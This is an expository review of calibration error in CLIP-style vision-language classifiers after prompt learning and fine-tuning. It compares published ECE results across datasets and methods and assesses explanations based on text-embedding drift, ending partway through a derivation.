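# Miscalibration of CLIP-style image classifiers after fine-tuning and prompt learning

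## How CLIP produces a confidence and how calibration is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an image classifier that works from written class names. OpenAI released it in 2021, and many CLIP-style models have followed. They all have an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To sort pet photographs by breed, a user types in the breed names, and the model picks the name whose vector is closest to the photograph's vector. It needs no labelled pet photographs for this.

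The model gives a confidence between 0 and 1 along with the class name it chooses. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the images it labels with confidence 0.8 should have the correct label. CLIP as released is fairly well calibrated on many datasets. Further training on a user's own labelled images usually raises accuracy but often worsens calibration, especially on classes absent from that training and on different kinds of images, such as sketches instead of photographs. Researchers have proposed several competing explanations, most of which attribute the miscalibration to a particular term in one short formula.

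### From a picture to a probability

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step they passed a batch of 32,768 images through an image encoder (a ResNet or a vision transformer, depending on the version) and their captions through a text encoder. A linear projection maps each output to a vector in a shared space, which is then scaled to length 1. CLIP measures the similarity of an image and a caption by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which for unit vectors equals the dot product. The training loss pushes this cosine up for each true pair and down for every mismatched pair in the batch.

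Classification reuses the same machinery. The user puts each class name into a prompt such as "a photo of a boxer", and the text encoder turns the prompt for class c into a text embedding w_c. The image encoder turns the image x into a vector z. Then:

logit of class c = s · cos(z, w_c)

p(c | x) = exp(logit of c) / sum of exp(logit of j) over all classes j on the list

Here s is the logit scale, about 100 in CLIP. The second line is the softmax function, which turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the largest logit is the prediction, and its probability is the confidence.

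The scale matters so much because CLIP's cosine similarities for competing classes can be very close together. Suppose three breeds get similarities of 0.28, 0.27 and 0.26. Softmax on the raw cosines would give nearly equal probabilities of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. At scale 100, the logits are 28, 27 and 26, and the top confidence is 0.67. If the gaps double, so that the similarities are 0.28, 0.26 and 0.24, the top confidence rises to 0.87. The predicted breed is the same, so accuracy doesn't change even though confidence is 20 points higher. (Adding the same amount to all three similarities would change nothing, since softmax depends only on differences.) Anything that spreads the logits apart without improving accuracy therefore makes a calibrated model overconfident.

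Radford and colleagues learned the scale of 100 along with the rest of the model, starting from the equivalent of about 14. They capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that. Later papers mostly treat it as a constant. Some papers write τ for the number that multiplies the cosines (100) and others for the number that divides them (0.01), and both may call it a temperature. "Logit scale" is the clearer name for the multiplier, which leaves "temperature" free for a number that divides the logits after training.

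The factor of 100 also may not suit a particular classification task. Radford and colleagues note that each pretraining step amounts to a classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each. Classifying images into ten types of land cover is a rather different problem. Confidence also depends on the length of the list of names. If 997 irrelevant names, each with a similarity of 0.20, are added to the three breeds at 0.28, 0.27 and 0.26, each new name gets a negligible probability, but together they lower the top confidence from 0.67 to about 0.54. A calibration figure for CLIP therefore applies only to the list of names used to measure it.

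The confidence also depends on the prompt's wording, because rewording the prompt changes the text embeddings. A class name alone can be ambiguous: "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete, and "crane" a bird or a machine. Radford and colleagues found that using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare name raised accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, by 1.3 points. Averaging the text embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. The frozen model is CLIP with hand-written prompts and no further training. Papers usually call it zero-shot CLIP.

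### Prompt learning, adapters and full fine-tuning

Prompt learning replaces the hand-written words with trained numbers. Kaiyang Zhou and colleagues introduced its best-known form, Context Optimization or CoOp, in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021). The input to the text encoder for class c becomes

t_c = (v₁, v₂, …, v_M, name of c)

where v₁ to v_M are trainable vectors that stand where the words "a photo of a" used to stand. The text encoder turns t_c into a new text embedding w_c, and the prediction rule then runs exactly as before. Training looks for the vectors that minimise the cross-entropy loss over N labelled images:

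loss = −(1/N) · sum of log p(y_i | x_i)

with y_i the correct class of image x_i. Yao, Zhang and Xu give the same rule in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (2023), with a division by τ in place of the multiplication by s.

CoOp freezes both encoders and keeps the logit scale at 100, so the image embeddings don't change and training can alter a confidence only by changing the text embeddings. In the version that matters for calibration on new classes, all classes share the same trained context vectors. A class with no training images therefore also gets a new text embedding when its name follows those vectors.

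The loss also keeps falling after the model classifies a training image correctly, so spreading the logits further can always lower it. In the example with three breeds, raising the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87 cuts the loss on that image from 0.41 to 0.14, although the prediction was already correct.

Adapters work on the encoders' outputs. The user computes the image and text embeddings once, stores them, and trains a small module on top. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) describes several designs. CLIP-Adapter adds a few fully connected layers and mixes their output with the original features. TIP-Adapter stores the features of the few labelled images in a cache and looks up similar ones at test time, so its basic form needs no training. TaskRes adds a learned correction to the text embeddings. Training an adapter takes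 less compute than prompt learning, which has to send gradients back through the text encoder at every step. The difference that matters for calibration is that some adapters change the image embedding used in the cosine similarity, which CoOp-style prompt learning leaves unchanged.

Full fine-tuning changes the encoders' weights. One such method, FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"), updates both encoders. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran it for 10 epochs alongside their prompt-learning experiments in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*. Updating both encoders changes both z and w_c, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a change in confidence.

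### From calibration to a single number

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe calibration as the problem of predicting "probability estimates representative of the true correctness likelihood". They found the neural networks of the time poorly calibrated, and proposed temperature scaling (dividing all logits by one fitted number) as a cheap repair. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, separate a strict definition from a practical one. Under the strict definition, the probability of every class has to be right. The practical one looks only at the predicted class:

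P(prediction is correct | confidence = q) = q, for every q between 0 and 1

The studies of CLIP use the practical definition. Calibration in this sense matters wherever someone acts on the model's confidence. Minderer and colleagues give the example of a medical system that passes its low-confidence cases to a physician, who would not review a mistake the system made with high confidence.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. For example, if it guesses at random among ten equally common classes and always reports a confidence of 0.10, its confidence matches its accuracy of 10%.

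To check calibration on real data, researchers sort the test images into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. A reliability diagram plots the two against each other. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration, points below it mean overconfidence (the model was right less often than its confidence implied), and points above it mean underconfidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number:

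ECE = sum over bins b of (n_b / n) · |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

where n_b is the number of images in bin b and n is the total.

For example, suppose a model gives 60 of 100 test images a confidence of 0.90 and classifies 75% of those correctly. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.60 and classifies 65% of those correctly. The first bin has a gap of 15 points between confidence and accuracy and a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 9 points. The second has a gap of 5 points and a weight of 0.4, so it contributes 2 points. The ECE is the sum, 11%.

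The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but ECE adds the sizes of the gaps and ignores their signs. The ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether the confidences are too high or too low, which matters because the fix for one is wrong for the other. ECE also depends on the binning. If all 100 images go into a single bin, the two gaps partly cancel. Average confidence is then 78% and accuracy is 71%, so the same model has an ECE of only 7%.

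Minderer and colleagues analyse how binning biases the ECE estimate. Coarse bins hide errors and bias the estimate downwards. Bins with few images bias it upwards, because their accuracy varies by chance and this variation is counted as calibration error. The upward bias also depends on the model's accuracy, and in their experiments the same set of models showed a positive or a negative relation between calibration and accuracy depending on the number of bins. One of the standard tests for CLIP uses 828 images of textures. By a rough calculation, if these were spread evenly over 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier with about 60% accuracy would still show an ECE of 4% to 5%. Differences of a percentage point or two on small test sets are therefore not very reliable.

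CLIP papers often use two variants of ECE. Adaptive calibration error sets the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. Proximity-informed ECE also groups images by their distance to their nearest neighbours in a reference set, so that overconfidence on unusual images cannot cancel out underconfidence on typical ones.

Minderer and colleagues compared two models from one family on a task where the user can decline a prediction for a fixed penalty. One model's classification error was 8 points lower, and the other's ECE was 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had the lower overall penalty for every share of declined predictions up to 70%. ECE differences this small are rarely a reason to give up accuracy, but calibration failures after adaptation can be much larger.

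### The two standard tests

The first test measures how adaptation affects classes it never covered. It grew out of a finding that CoOp's inventors reported in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022), that the learned vectors did not carry over to other classes of the same dataset. The researcher splits a dataset's classes into two halves, trains on one half with 16 labelled images per class, and tests on both. The papers call the halves "base" and "new" classes; this report calls them trained classes and new classes. Each half has its own list of names at test time, so the model never has to choose between a trained class and a new one. This makes the task easier than real use, where both kinds of class would be on one list.

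Researchers usually run this evaluation on 11 datasets, from ImageNet to pets, cars, aircraft, textures and satellite images. According to Wang and colleagues, the ImageNet split has 8,000 training images and 25,000 test images of new classes, while the split for EuroSAT, the satellite dataset, has 80 training images. An average over the 11 datasets gives these two equal weight.

The second test keeps the classes but changes the kind of image, which is called covariate shift. Training uses 16 images of each ImageNet class, and testing uses four other datasets with ImageNet classes. ImageNet-V2 is a new set of photographs collected by closely following the original procedure, so the shift is mild. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains images selected because they were hard for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.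 ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, and Minderer and colleagues keep only the logits for those 200 before computing anything else. Using fewer classes itself affects the confidences, so these two datasets differ from ImageNet in more than the kind of image.

### How well calibrated the frozen model is

Wang, Li and Wei (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, measured the frozen model on both halves of all 11 datasets. They used CLIP ViT-B/16, as do most later experiments on the subject. It is a mid-sized version whose image encoder splits images into 16-by-16-pixel patches. In the table, "trained-class half" means the classes that other methods train on. The frozen model was trained on neither half.

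| Dataset | ECE, trained-class half (%) | ECE, new-class half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | 1.51 | 2.09 |
| Food101 | 1.57 | 1.83 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 1.59 | 3.48 |
| OxfordPets | 2.25 | 3.42 |
| FGVCAircraft | 3.03 | 6.55 |
| Flowers102 | 3.11 | 4.91 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 3.24 | 5.52 |
| StanfordCars | 3.74 | 3.31 |
| DTD (textures) | 4.53 | 8.89 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 6.49 | 1.60 |
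| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 8.35 | 9.12 |
| Average | 3.58 | 4.61 |

The averages of about 3.6% and 4.6% are the baseline for most of the comparisons that follow in the literature. The adaptive variant gives almost the same averages, 3.62% and 4.58%. The proximity-informed one gives 6.35% and 6.55%, which is no surprise, since finer groups leave less room for errors to cancel. (Wang, Li and Wei also print a combined ECE of 4.10% under the heading "harmonic mean". It is really the ordinary average of the two halves, and so are the combined figures for the other methods in that table.)

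Calibration fails most clearly on satellite images, where ECE is above 8% on both halves. CLIP also classifies these images poorly. Radford and colleagues list satellite image classification among its weaknesses, and on EuroSAT the frozen model did worse than a classifier trained on CLIP's own features with one example per class. Calibration is nearly as poor for textures on the new-class half, but that figure is uncertain because Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the other paper, report 6.86% for the same model on the same half. All their other figures for the frozen model agree, and this one difference lowers their average to 4.43%.

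Calibration error does not simply follow accuracy. CLIP recognises the everyday objects in Caltech101 very well, yet its ECE on one half of the dataset is 6.49%. Wang, Li and Wei found an ECE of 1.86% on ImageNet and, on its shifted versions, 2.44% on V2, 3.51% on R, 4.88% on Sketch and 8.34% on A. Accuracy is nearly the same on Sketch and A, at 46% and 48%, but the ECE is much larger on A.

The claim that frozen CLIP is well calibrated comes from Minderer and colleagues in 2021, whose finding was narrower than later citations suggest. They tested 180 models, only two of which were CLIP models, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with a ViT-B/32. CLIP was the only model family in the study not trained on ImageNet's labels. They found that on ordinary ImageNet images CLIP is "well-calibrated given its accuracy", meaning in comparison with other models of the same accuracy. They did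 not test CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder, and their finding does not imply that the calibration error will be small on textures or satellite images.

Three years later, *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison, between 35 vision-language models and models trained on ImageNet. The 35 included CLIP models trained on 3 million to 2 billion image-text pairs, and related models such as SigLIP and BLIP. As released, the vision-language models were not reliably better calibrated than the ImageNet models, some of which had a lower ECE. After temperature scaling, the vision-language models were clearly better calibrated, with an average ECE of about 5%, against 15% for the ImageNet models. Tu and colleagues cite their own 2023 work, which found that CLIP models are not always well calibrated and traced this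 to the source and quantity of their training data.

The two studies are compatible. If dividing every logit by one number removes most of the calibration error, then much of that error came from a logit scale that did not suit the task, and the differences in logit spacing between images were already informative. For the original ViT-B/16, the scale of 100 happens to suit most of the 11 datasets reasonably well. Another CLIP-style model trained on different data may be worse calibrated even before adaptation.

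## Measured miscalibration on new classes and shifted images

Learning a prompt on half of a dataset's classes can triple the calibration error on the other half. Wang, Li and Wei measured an average new-class ECE of 14.58% for CoOp over the 11 standard datasets and three runs, compared with 4.61% for the frozen model. These figures date from 2024 and remain in the final version of the paper, published at ICML in 2025, although two of its side comparisons give 14.49% for CoOp.

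Other prompt-learning methods damage calibration much less. CoCoOp uses a small network to compute a term from each image and adds it to CoOp's vectors. MaPLe trains vectors in the image encoder as well as the text encoder. KgCoOp trains the same vectors as CoOp but adds a loss penalty that keeps the text embeddings of the trained classes close to those of the hand-written prompt. DePT adds a second classification head to CoOp.

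The table shows results from Wang, Li and Wei, from the 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues, and from *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026). All three studies used CLIP ViT-B/16 and 16 images per class.

| Model | New-class accuracy (%), Wang, Li and Wei | New-class ECE (%), Wang, Li and Wei | New-class ECE (%), Wang and colleagues | New-class ECE (%), Sharifdeen and colleagues |
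|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 74.32 | 4.61 | 4.43 | 4.43 |
| CoOp | 61.74 | 14.58 | 13.84 | 12.45 |
| DePT | 65.04 | 14.58 | – | – |
| CoCoOp | 72.47 | 6.14 | 6.29 | 5.55 (without ImageNet) |
| MaPLe | 73.89 | 5.46 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| KgCoOp | 72.21 | 4.48 | 4.36 | 3.71 |

CoOp is by far the worst calibrated of the methods that all three studies tested, and KgCoOp is slightly better calibrated than the frozen model. This agreement is some evidence that the ranking holds across training settings, because Sharifdeen and colleagues used a higher learning rate and smaller batches than the other two studies. But their figures for the frozen model are nearly identical to the 2024 ones, so those figures hardly count as a separate measurement.

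The choice of error measure makes little difference. CoOp's new-class error is 14.50% by adaptive ECE and 15.27% by proximity-informed ECE, both far above the frozen model's figures. The problem also occurs across image encoders. On the flowers dataset, Wang and colleagues measured a new-class ECE for CoOp of 18.34% with ViT-B/16, 21.07% with the coarser ViT-B/32 and 15.72% with a ResNet-50. Adapters and full fine-tuning can also miscalibrate CLIP. On the trained classes, CoOp's error is much smaller in most measurements, though the studies disagree about whether prompt learning leaves the model overconfident or underconfident there.

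### From pets to aircraft

CoOp's average hides an enormous spread. In the 2024 results its new-class ECE runs from 1.83% on pets to 28.44% on aircraft, and the later measurements show the same pattern:

| Dataset | CoOp accuracy (%), Sharifdeen and colleagues | ECE (%), Wang and colleagues | ECE (%), Wang, Li and Wei | ECE (%), Sharifdeen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | 96.5 | 1.83 | 1.57 | 1.67 |
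| Food101 | 90.6 | 3.83 | 4.42 | 3.03 |
| Caltech101 | 94.2 | 4.08 | 4.11 | 2.16 |
| ImageNet | 59.1 | 10.69 | 10.40 | 10.69 |
| StanfordCars | 65.3 | 12.50 | 11.81 | 11.73 |
| EuroSAT | 64.7 | 12.71 | 15.50 | 11.88 |
| SUN397 | 70.8 | 13.70 | 15.98 | 13.70 |
| Flowers102 | 69.9 | 18.34 | 19.84 | 12.13 |
| UCF101 | 62.8 | 19.24 | 18.09 | 18.74 |
| DTD | 53.0 | 26.86 | 26.49 | 20.82 |
| FGVCAircraft | 24.8 | 28.44 | 32.12 | 30.44 |

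(The identical figures for ImageNet and SUN397 in the first and last ECE columns suggest that the later paper reused the earlier results.)

Part of this spread arises because accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that is right 96.5% of the time can be overconfident by at most 3.5 points overall, because confidence can't exceed 100%. The three datasets with the smallest errors are also the three on which CoOp is right more than 90% of the time. On aircraft, where CoOp is right a quarter of the time, it could be overconfident by up to 75 points. A low ECE on pets is therefore weak evidence that prompt learning left the confidences there unchanged.

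CoOp also improves calibration on Pets, where the frozen model's ECE is higher, at 3.42%. The frozen model classifies 97.1% of these images correctly, so overconfidence could explain at most 2.9 points of its ECE. Some of its predictions must therefore be underconfident, and a general rise in confidence would bring those closer to their actual accuracy.

### Lost accuracy and inflated confidence

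A model can become overconfident because its confidence rises or because its accuracy falls. Average overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so:

change in overconfidence = rise in average confidence + fall in accuracy

CoOp's loss of accuracy on new classes is large, although most discussions of CoOp concentrate on the rise in confidence. In the results of Wang, Li and Wei, CoOp raises accuracy on the trained classes from 69.49% to 82.97% and lowers it on the new classes from 74.32% to 61.74%. If the frozen model were perfectly calibrated on the new classes, with accuracy and average confidence both at 74.3%, and tuning left average confidence unchanged, the fall in accuracy alone would open a gap of 12.6 points. CoOp's ECE is only 10 points above the frozen model's, so lost accuracy could in principle account for the whole increase.

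The published figures also set an upper limit on the rise in confidence. The difference between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, which averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their signs. CoOp's average confidence on new classes was therefore at most 61.7 + 14.6 = 76.3%, and the frozen model's was at least 74.3 − 4.6 = 69.7%. So average confidence rose by at most 6.6 points, about half the fall in accuracy, and may not have risen at all.

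This is hard to reconcile with Wang, Li and Wei's own explanation. They attribute CoOp's overconfidence to a rise in confidence that does not match the "nearly unchanged accuracy on new classes". That description is accurate for MaPLe, which loses 0.4 points, and roughly accurate for CoCoOp and KgCoOp, which lose about 2. But CoOp and DePT, the two methods in the first table with very large calibration errors, lose 12.6 and 9.3 points. Wang, Li and Wei also plotted average confidence on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, and found that tuning raised it on both trained and new classes. Inflated confidence therefore explains some of the overconfidence there, but a complete explanation also has to include the lost accuracy.

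The loss is easy to overlook in the table of accuracies, because the row labelled "HM", for harmonic mean, again holds ordinary averages. These are 72.36% for CoOp and 71.90% for the frozen model, so tuning appears to help overall. A true harmonic mean, which penalises a large gap between the two accuracies, puts the frozen model ahead, at 71.82% to CoOp's 70.80%.

Sharifdeen and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy, from 74.30% to 68.32%, and an ECE of 12.45%. If the frozen model started out well calibrated, the 6-point loss of accuracy cannot fully explain the 8-point increase in ECE. Whether lost accuracy or inflated confidence matters more therefore seems to depend partly on the prompt-training method.

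Their results for individual datasets allow a rough split. If CoOp is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that on textures, CoOp was overconfident in every bin that contained images. In the bin for confidences around 0.9, the gap was 41.6 points, so those predictions were right about half the time. For the other datasets, we are assuming that CoOp is overconfident throughout, so the CoOp column in the next table is an upper limit. The frozen model's average confidence could be above or below its accuracy, so it is given as a range.

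| Dataset | Frozen accuracy (%) | CoOp accuracy (%) | Frozen confidence (%), possible range | CoOp confidence (%), estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft | 36 | 25 | 29–42 | 55 |
| DTD | 61 | 53 | 54–67 | 74 |
| Flowers102 | 78 | 70 | 73–82 | 82 |
| UCF101 | 79 | 63 | 73–84 | 82 |
| StanfordCars | 75 | 65 | 72–78 | 77 |

On aircraft, confidence rose by at least 13 points and accuracy fell by 11, so both contributed to the new overconfidence. Confidence also rose by at least 6 points on textures. On cars, confidence rose by no more than 5 points while accuracy fell by 10, so most of the new overconfidence comes from wrong answers that the frozen model would have got right. The same is true of human actions (UCF101), where confidence rose by no more than 9 points and accuracy fell by 16. Only the figures for flowers could be explained by either higher confidence or lower accuracy.

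(The table leaves out some datasets whose printed figures look doubtful. For ImageNet, Sharifdeen and colleagues give the frozen model a new-class accuracy of 72.40%, which repeats its trained-class accuracy. Their own average implies about 68%. For EuroSAT they give CoOp and KgCoOp exactly the same accuracy, 64.68%.)

Confidence can become far more inflated than this on images unlike anything CLIP handles well. Wang, Li and Wei also tested prompts on pathMNIST, a dataset of pathology tissue images. The frozen model does poorly on the new classes, with 44.71% accuracy and an ECE of 15.27%. CoOp reaches 92.52% accuracy and an ECE of 1.56% on the tissue types it was trained on, but 31.58% accuracy and an ECE of 61.28% on the new types. If CoOp is overconfident throughout, its average confidence on the new types is about 93%, almost the same as its accuracy on the trained types. The frozen model's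 average confidence was at most 60%, so confidence rose by at least 33 points, while accuracy fell by 13. Checking calibration only on the trained types would not reveal this. KgCoOp has an ECE of 12.45% on the new types, slightly better than the frozen model.

### The same classes in different kinds of image

Covariate shift allows a cleaner comparison, because CoOp is about as accurate as the frozen model. On the four shifted versions of ImageNet, Wang, Li and Wei found an average accuracy of 57.19% for the frozen model and 57.72% for CoOp. Average ECE still rose from 4.79% to 7.18%, which lost accuracy can't explain.

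| Test set | Frozen ECE (%) | CoOp ECE (%) | MaPLe ECE (%) | Frozen accuracy (%) | CoOp accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (no shift) | 1.86 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 66.73 | 71.44 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.44 | 4.19 | 2.56 | 60.87 | 63.55 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.88 | 8.40 | 4.88 | 46.09 | 45.76 |
| ImageNet-A | 8.34 | 15.34 | 12.42 | 47.81 | 47.81 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.51 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 73.98 | 73.74 |
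| Average of the four shifts | 4.79 | 7.18 | 5.23 | 57.19 | 57.72 |

On ordinary ImageNet images, CoOp raises accuracy by almost 5 points and slightly improves calibration, so confidence must have risen by a similar amount. On sketches and the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, its ECE nearly doubles without a comparable change in accuracy. Its ECE is also higher than the frozen model's on the new photographs of V2, although CoOp is more accurate there.

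On ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions, CoOp instead lowers the ECE, from 3.51% to 0.80%, at nearly the same accuracy. The simplest explanation is that the frozen model is underconfident on these images, as it partly is on pets, and that CoOp raises confidence on all kinds of images. This would improve calibration where the frozen model was underconfident and worsen it where the model was already well calibrated or overconfident. Wang, Li and Wei don't report the direction of the errors on the shifted sets, so this remains an inference. If it is correct, an improvement on one kind of image is very weak evidence of an improvement on another. MaPLe also raises the ECE on ImageNet-A and lowers it on ImageNet-R, but its increase on ImageNet-A is smaller than CoOp's.

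Sharifdeen and colleagues report much lower calibration errors for MaPLe on ImageNet-A, about 2.5%. Their accuracy is 68%, against 48% in the earlier study, so they evidently tested on an easier version of the task, perhaps with a shorter list of classes. On both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, they also report accuracies for trained and new classes that match to two decimal places. Two separate sets of classes are very unlikely to produce such matches, so I would not put much weight on these figures.

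### Cases where prompt learning helps

Prompt learning doesn't always harm calibration on new classes. Wang and colleagues (2024) reported a new-class ECE of 1.59% on ImageNet for ProDA, which learns a distribution over prompts instead of a single one, compared with 2.09% for the frozen model and 10.69% for CoOp. On the half of ImageNet's classes used for training, ProDA was worse calibrated than the frozen model, with an ECE of 4.82% compared with 1.51%.

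Four of the seven methods in that study had an average new-class ECE below the frozen model's 4.43%: PromptSRC (3.84%), ProGrad (4.22%), ProDA (4.27%) and KgCoOp (4.36%). Wang and colleagues note that PromptSRC, ProGrad and KgCoOp use the frozen model as a teacher during training. Most of these reductions are well under a percentage point, too small to show a real improvement over the frozen model, but the results do show that a learned prompt doesn't have to triple the error as CoOp's did.

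Later work also failed to reproduce ProDA's good result. In 2026, Sharifdeen and colleagues measured an average new-class ECE of 9.03% for ProDA on the ten datasets other than ImageNet, compared with an average of 4.5% on the same datasets in the 2024 study. The two studies differ most on satellite images, where ProDA's ECE was 4.84% in 2024 and 21.85% in 2026, and on the scenes of SUN397, where it was 1.49% and 14.08%.

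## The view that class descriptions drift apart

CoOp can change a model's confidence only by moving the text embeddings of the class names, but this doesn't show which kind of movement makes the model overconfident on new classes. In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed that the embeddings of new class names drift away from those of the trained classes. Later that year, Wang, Li and Wei argued that training spreads all the embeddings apart, and attributed the spread to the cross-entropy loss.

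### From the loss to names it never used

The argument starts with a single training image. To lower the cross-entropy loss, training brings the image closer to the correct text embedding and takes it further from the wrong ones. If every text embedding could move freely, and ignoring the rescaling to length 1, one training step would move the embedding of class c in proportion to

s · (y_c − p_c) · z

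where z is the image embedding, p_c is the probability the model currently gives to class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the earlier example with three breeds, the probabilities were about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first breed is correct, its name moves towards the image with a weight of 0.33, and the other two move away with weights of 0.24 and 0.09.

Since the image embedding stays fixed, Wang, Li and Wei conclude that the text embeddings move farther apart. The embeddings of new class names also move, because their prompts begin with the same learned vectors and no term in the loss keeps them in place. If the learned vectors spread the trained names apart, they may well do the same to other names from the same dataset.

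On this view, when the embeddings of the class names lie further apart, their similarities to a given image differ more, so the gap between the top logit and the others widens. Softmax turns the wider gap into higher confidence. Accuracy has also risen on the trained classes, which roughly justifies the higher confidence there, but it hasn't risen on the new classes, so the model becomes overconfident on them.

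### Two measures of distance

The 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues measures how close a new class lies to the trained ones. Its proximity score is

proximity of class c = exp(−average distance from w_c to its K nearest trained-class embeddings)

where the distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between unit vectors. The score is 1 for a name that coincides with its trained neighbours and falls as the name moves away. An average distance of 0.5 gives a proximity of 0.61, and a distance of 0.7 gives 0.50.

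Wang, Li and Wei use a feature divergence score instead. For each text embedding in a set, they take the average distance to its nearest neighbours in the same set, and then average over the whole set. They compute the score for the trained and the new classes. (They give cosine similarity as an example of the distance, but similarity falls as vectors move apart, so the score needs something like 1 minus the cosine.)

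The two scores don't always change together. Suppose tuning adds the same vector to the embedding of every new class, moving them all away from the trained classes. Their proximity falls, but the distances among them stay the same. Their logits for a given image all change by the same amount, which has no effect on softmax. Since the standard test for new classes leaves the trained names off the list, a uniform drift away from them can't cause overconfidence by itself (apart from small effects of rescaling the vectors to length 1).

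The 2024 paper suggests a different link between drift and overconfidence. If a class name lies outside the region of text embeddings that the model learned during tuning, its embedding may no longer line up well with the images, and the model's confidence is then unsuitable. This explanation fits CoOp's loss of accuracy on new classes better than the later one does, because poorly aligned names would also produce wrong answers.

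### Evidence from cars and human actions

Wang and colleagues first looked for the drift in a two-dimensional plot of image and text embeddings from DTD, the texture dataset. In the frozen model, the text embeddings lie fairly close together. After CoOp, a visible gap separates the text embeddings of the trained classes from those of the new ones.

They then grouped the StanfordCars test images by the class the tuned model predicted. For each class, they compared the proximity of its name with the model's average confidence and calibration error, counting overconfidence as positive and underconfidence as negative. Classes with lower proximity had higher confidence and were more overconfident. They reached the same conclusion after repeating the analysis on seven other datasets, with prompts from several tuning methods.

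This evidence is correlational, and at least two other things could produce the pattern. First, an unusual name may lie far from the trained names and also belong to a class that the model recognises poorly. Second, the pattern could come from how images are grouped. Each image is assigned to the class with the highest logit, and if that class's name is unlike the others on the list, its logit will tend to be the highest by a wide margin. Confidence would then depend on how isolated the name is among the names on the list, and its distance from the trained classes would only roughly indicate that. Wang and colleagues partly address the first problem with a second score, which divides a class's proximity after tuning by its proximity in the frozen model. A name that was already unusual gets a low score only if tuning moved it further away. Confidence was again higher for classes with lower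 scores.

Distance between names seems to carry more information about the error than distance between images. On the new classes of ImageNet, density-ratio calibration, an existing method that uses how close a test image lies to its neighbours, lowered CoOp's ECE from 10.69% to 8.08%. Distance-aware calibration, which Wang and colleagues based on text distances, lowered it to 5.67%. Using both methods lowered it to 3.29%, so image distances contain some information that text distances lack.

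Wang, Li and Wei's experiment on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, is stronger evidence because they changed the text embeddings deliberately. They trained prompts with different weights λ on KgCoOp's penalty, which keeps the text embeddings of the trained classes close to those from hand-written prompts, and measured divergence and confidence at each weight. A weight of 0 gives CoOp, and KgCoOp normally uses 8.

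Without the penalty, divergence was clearly higher than in the frozen model on both new and trained classes. As λ increased, divergence fell on both and approached the frozen model's level, and confidence returned to about where it had been before tuning. On the new classes of UCF101, the ECE is 18.09% for CoOp and 2.95% for KgCoOp. If the argument is right, the penalty should also worsen calibration on the trained classes, because it holds confidence down while accuracy rises. Their averages over all 11 datasets are consistent with this. KgCoOp's ECE on trained classes is 5.82%, compared with 3.07% for CoOp, and they attribute the difference to underconfidence.

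The experiment shows that keeping the text embeddings near their original positions prevents the overconfidence. It doesn't isolate divergence as the cause, because the penalty also restores the embeddings' other properties, including their alignment with the images. Over the 11 datasets, KgCoOp's new-class ECE is 10.1 points lower than CoOp's, and its accuracy is 10.5 points higher. The recovered accuracy could account for most of the drop in ECE, even if divergence had no separate effect.

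Another experiment has the same limitation. Wang, Li and Wei applied a similar penalty directly to the names of the new classes used in the test, which a real user would not know in advance. CoOp's new-class ECE fell from 14.58% to 4.34%, close to the frozen model's 4.61%. But if the name embeddings stay near their original positions and the image embeddings don't move, the predictions must also stay close to the frozen model's.

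They also measured the logits on DTD. After tuning, the gap between the highest logit and the average of the others widened on both trained and new classes, for CoCoOp, MaPLe, PromptSRC and CoPrompt as well as CoOp. The argument predicts this, but the average of the other logits is a poor guide to confidence, which depends mostly on the closest competitors. For example, a list of 24 class names might have a top logit of 28, one competitor at 27 and 22 names at 20. If those 22 fall to 15, the gap grows from 7.7 to 12.5, but the confidence stays at 0.73.

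### What the appendix proves

Wang, Li and Wei support the last part of the argument with a proposition in their appendix. It considers two classes whose logits z₁ and z₂ are independent draws from the same normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean μ cancels in the softmax, and the confidence is

confidence = sigmoid(|z₁ − z₂|), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The difference z₁ − z₂ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2σ². Substituting this gives

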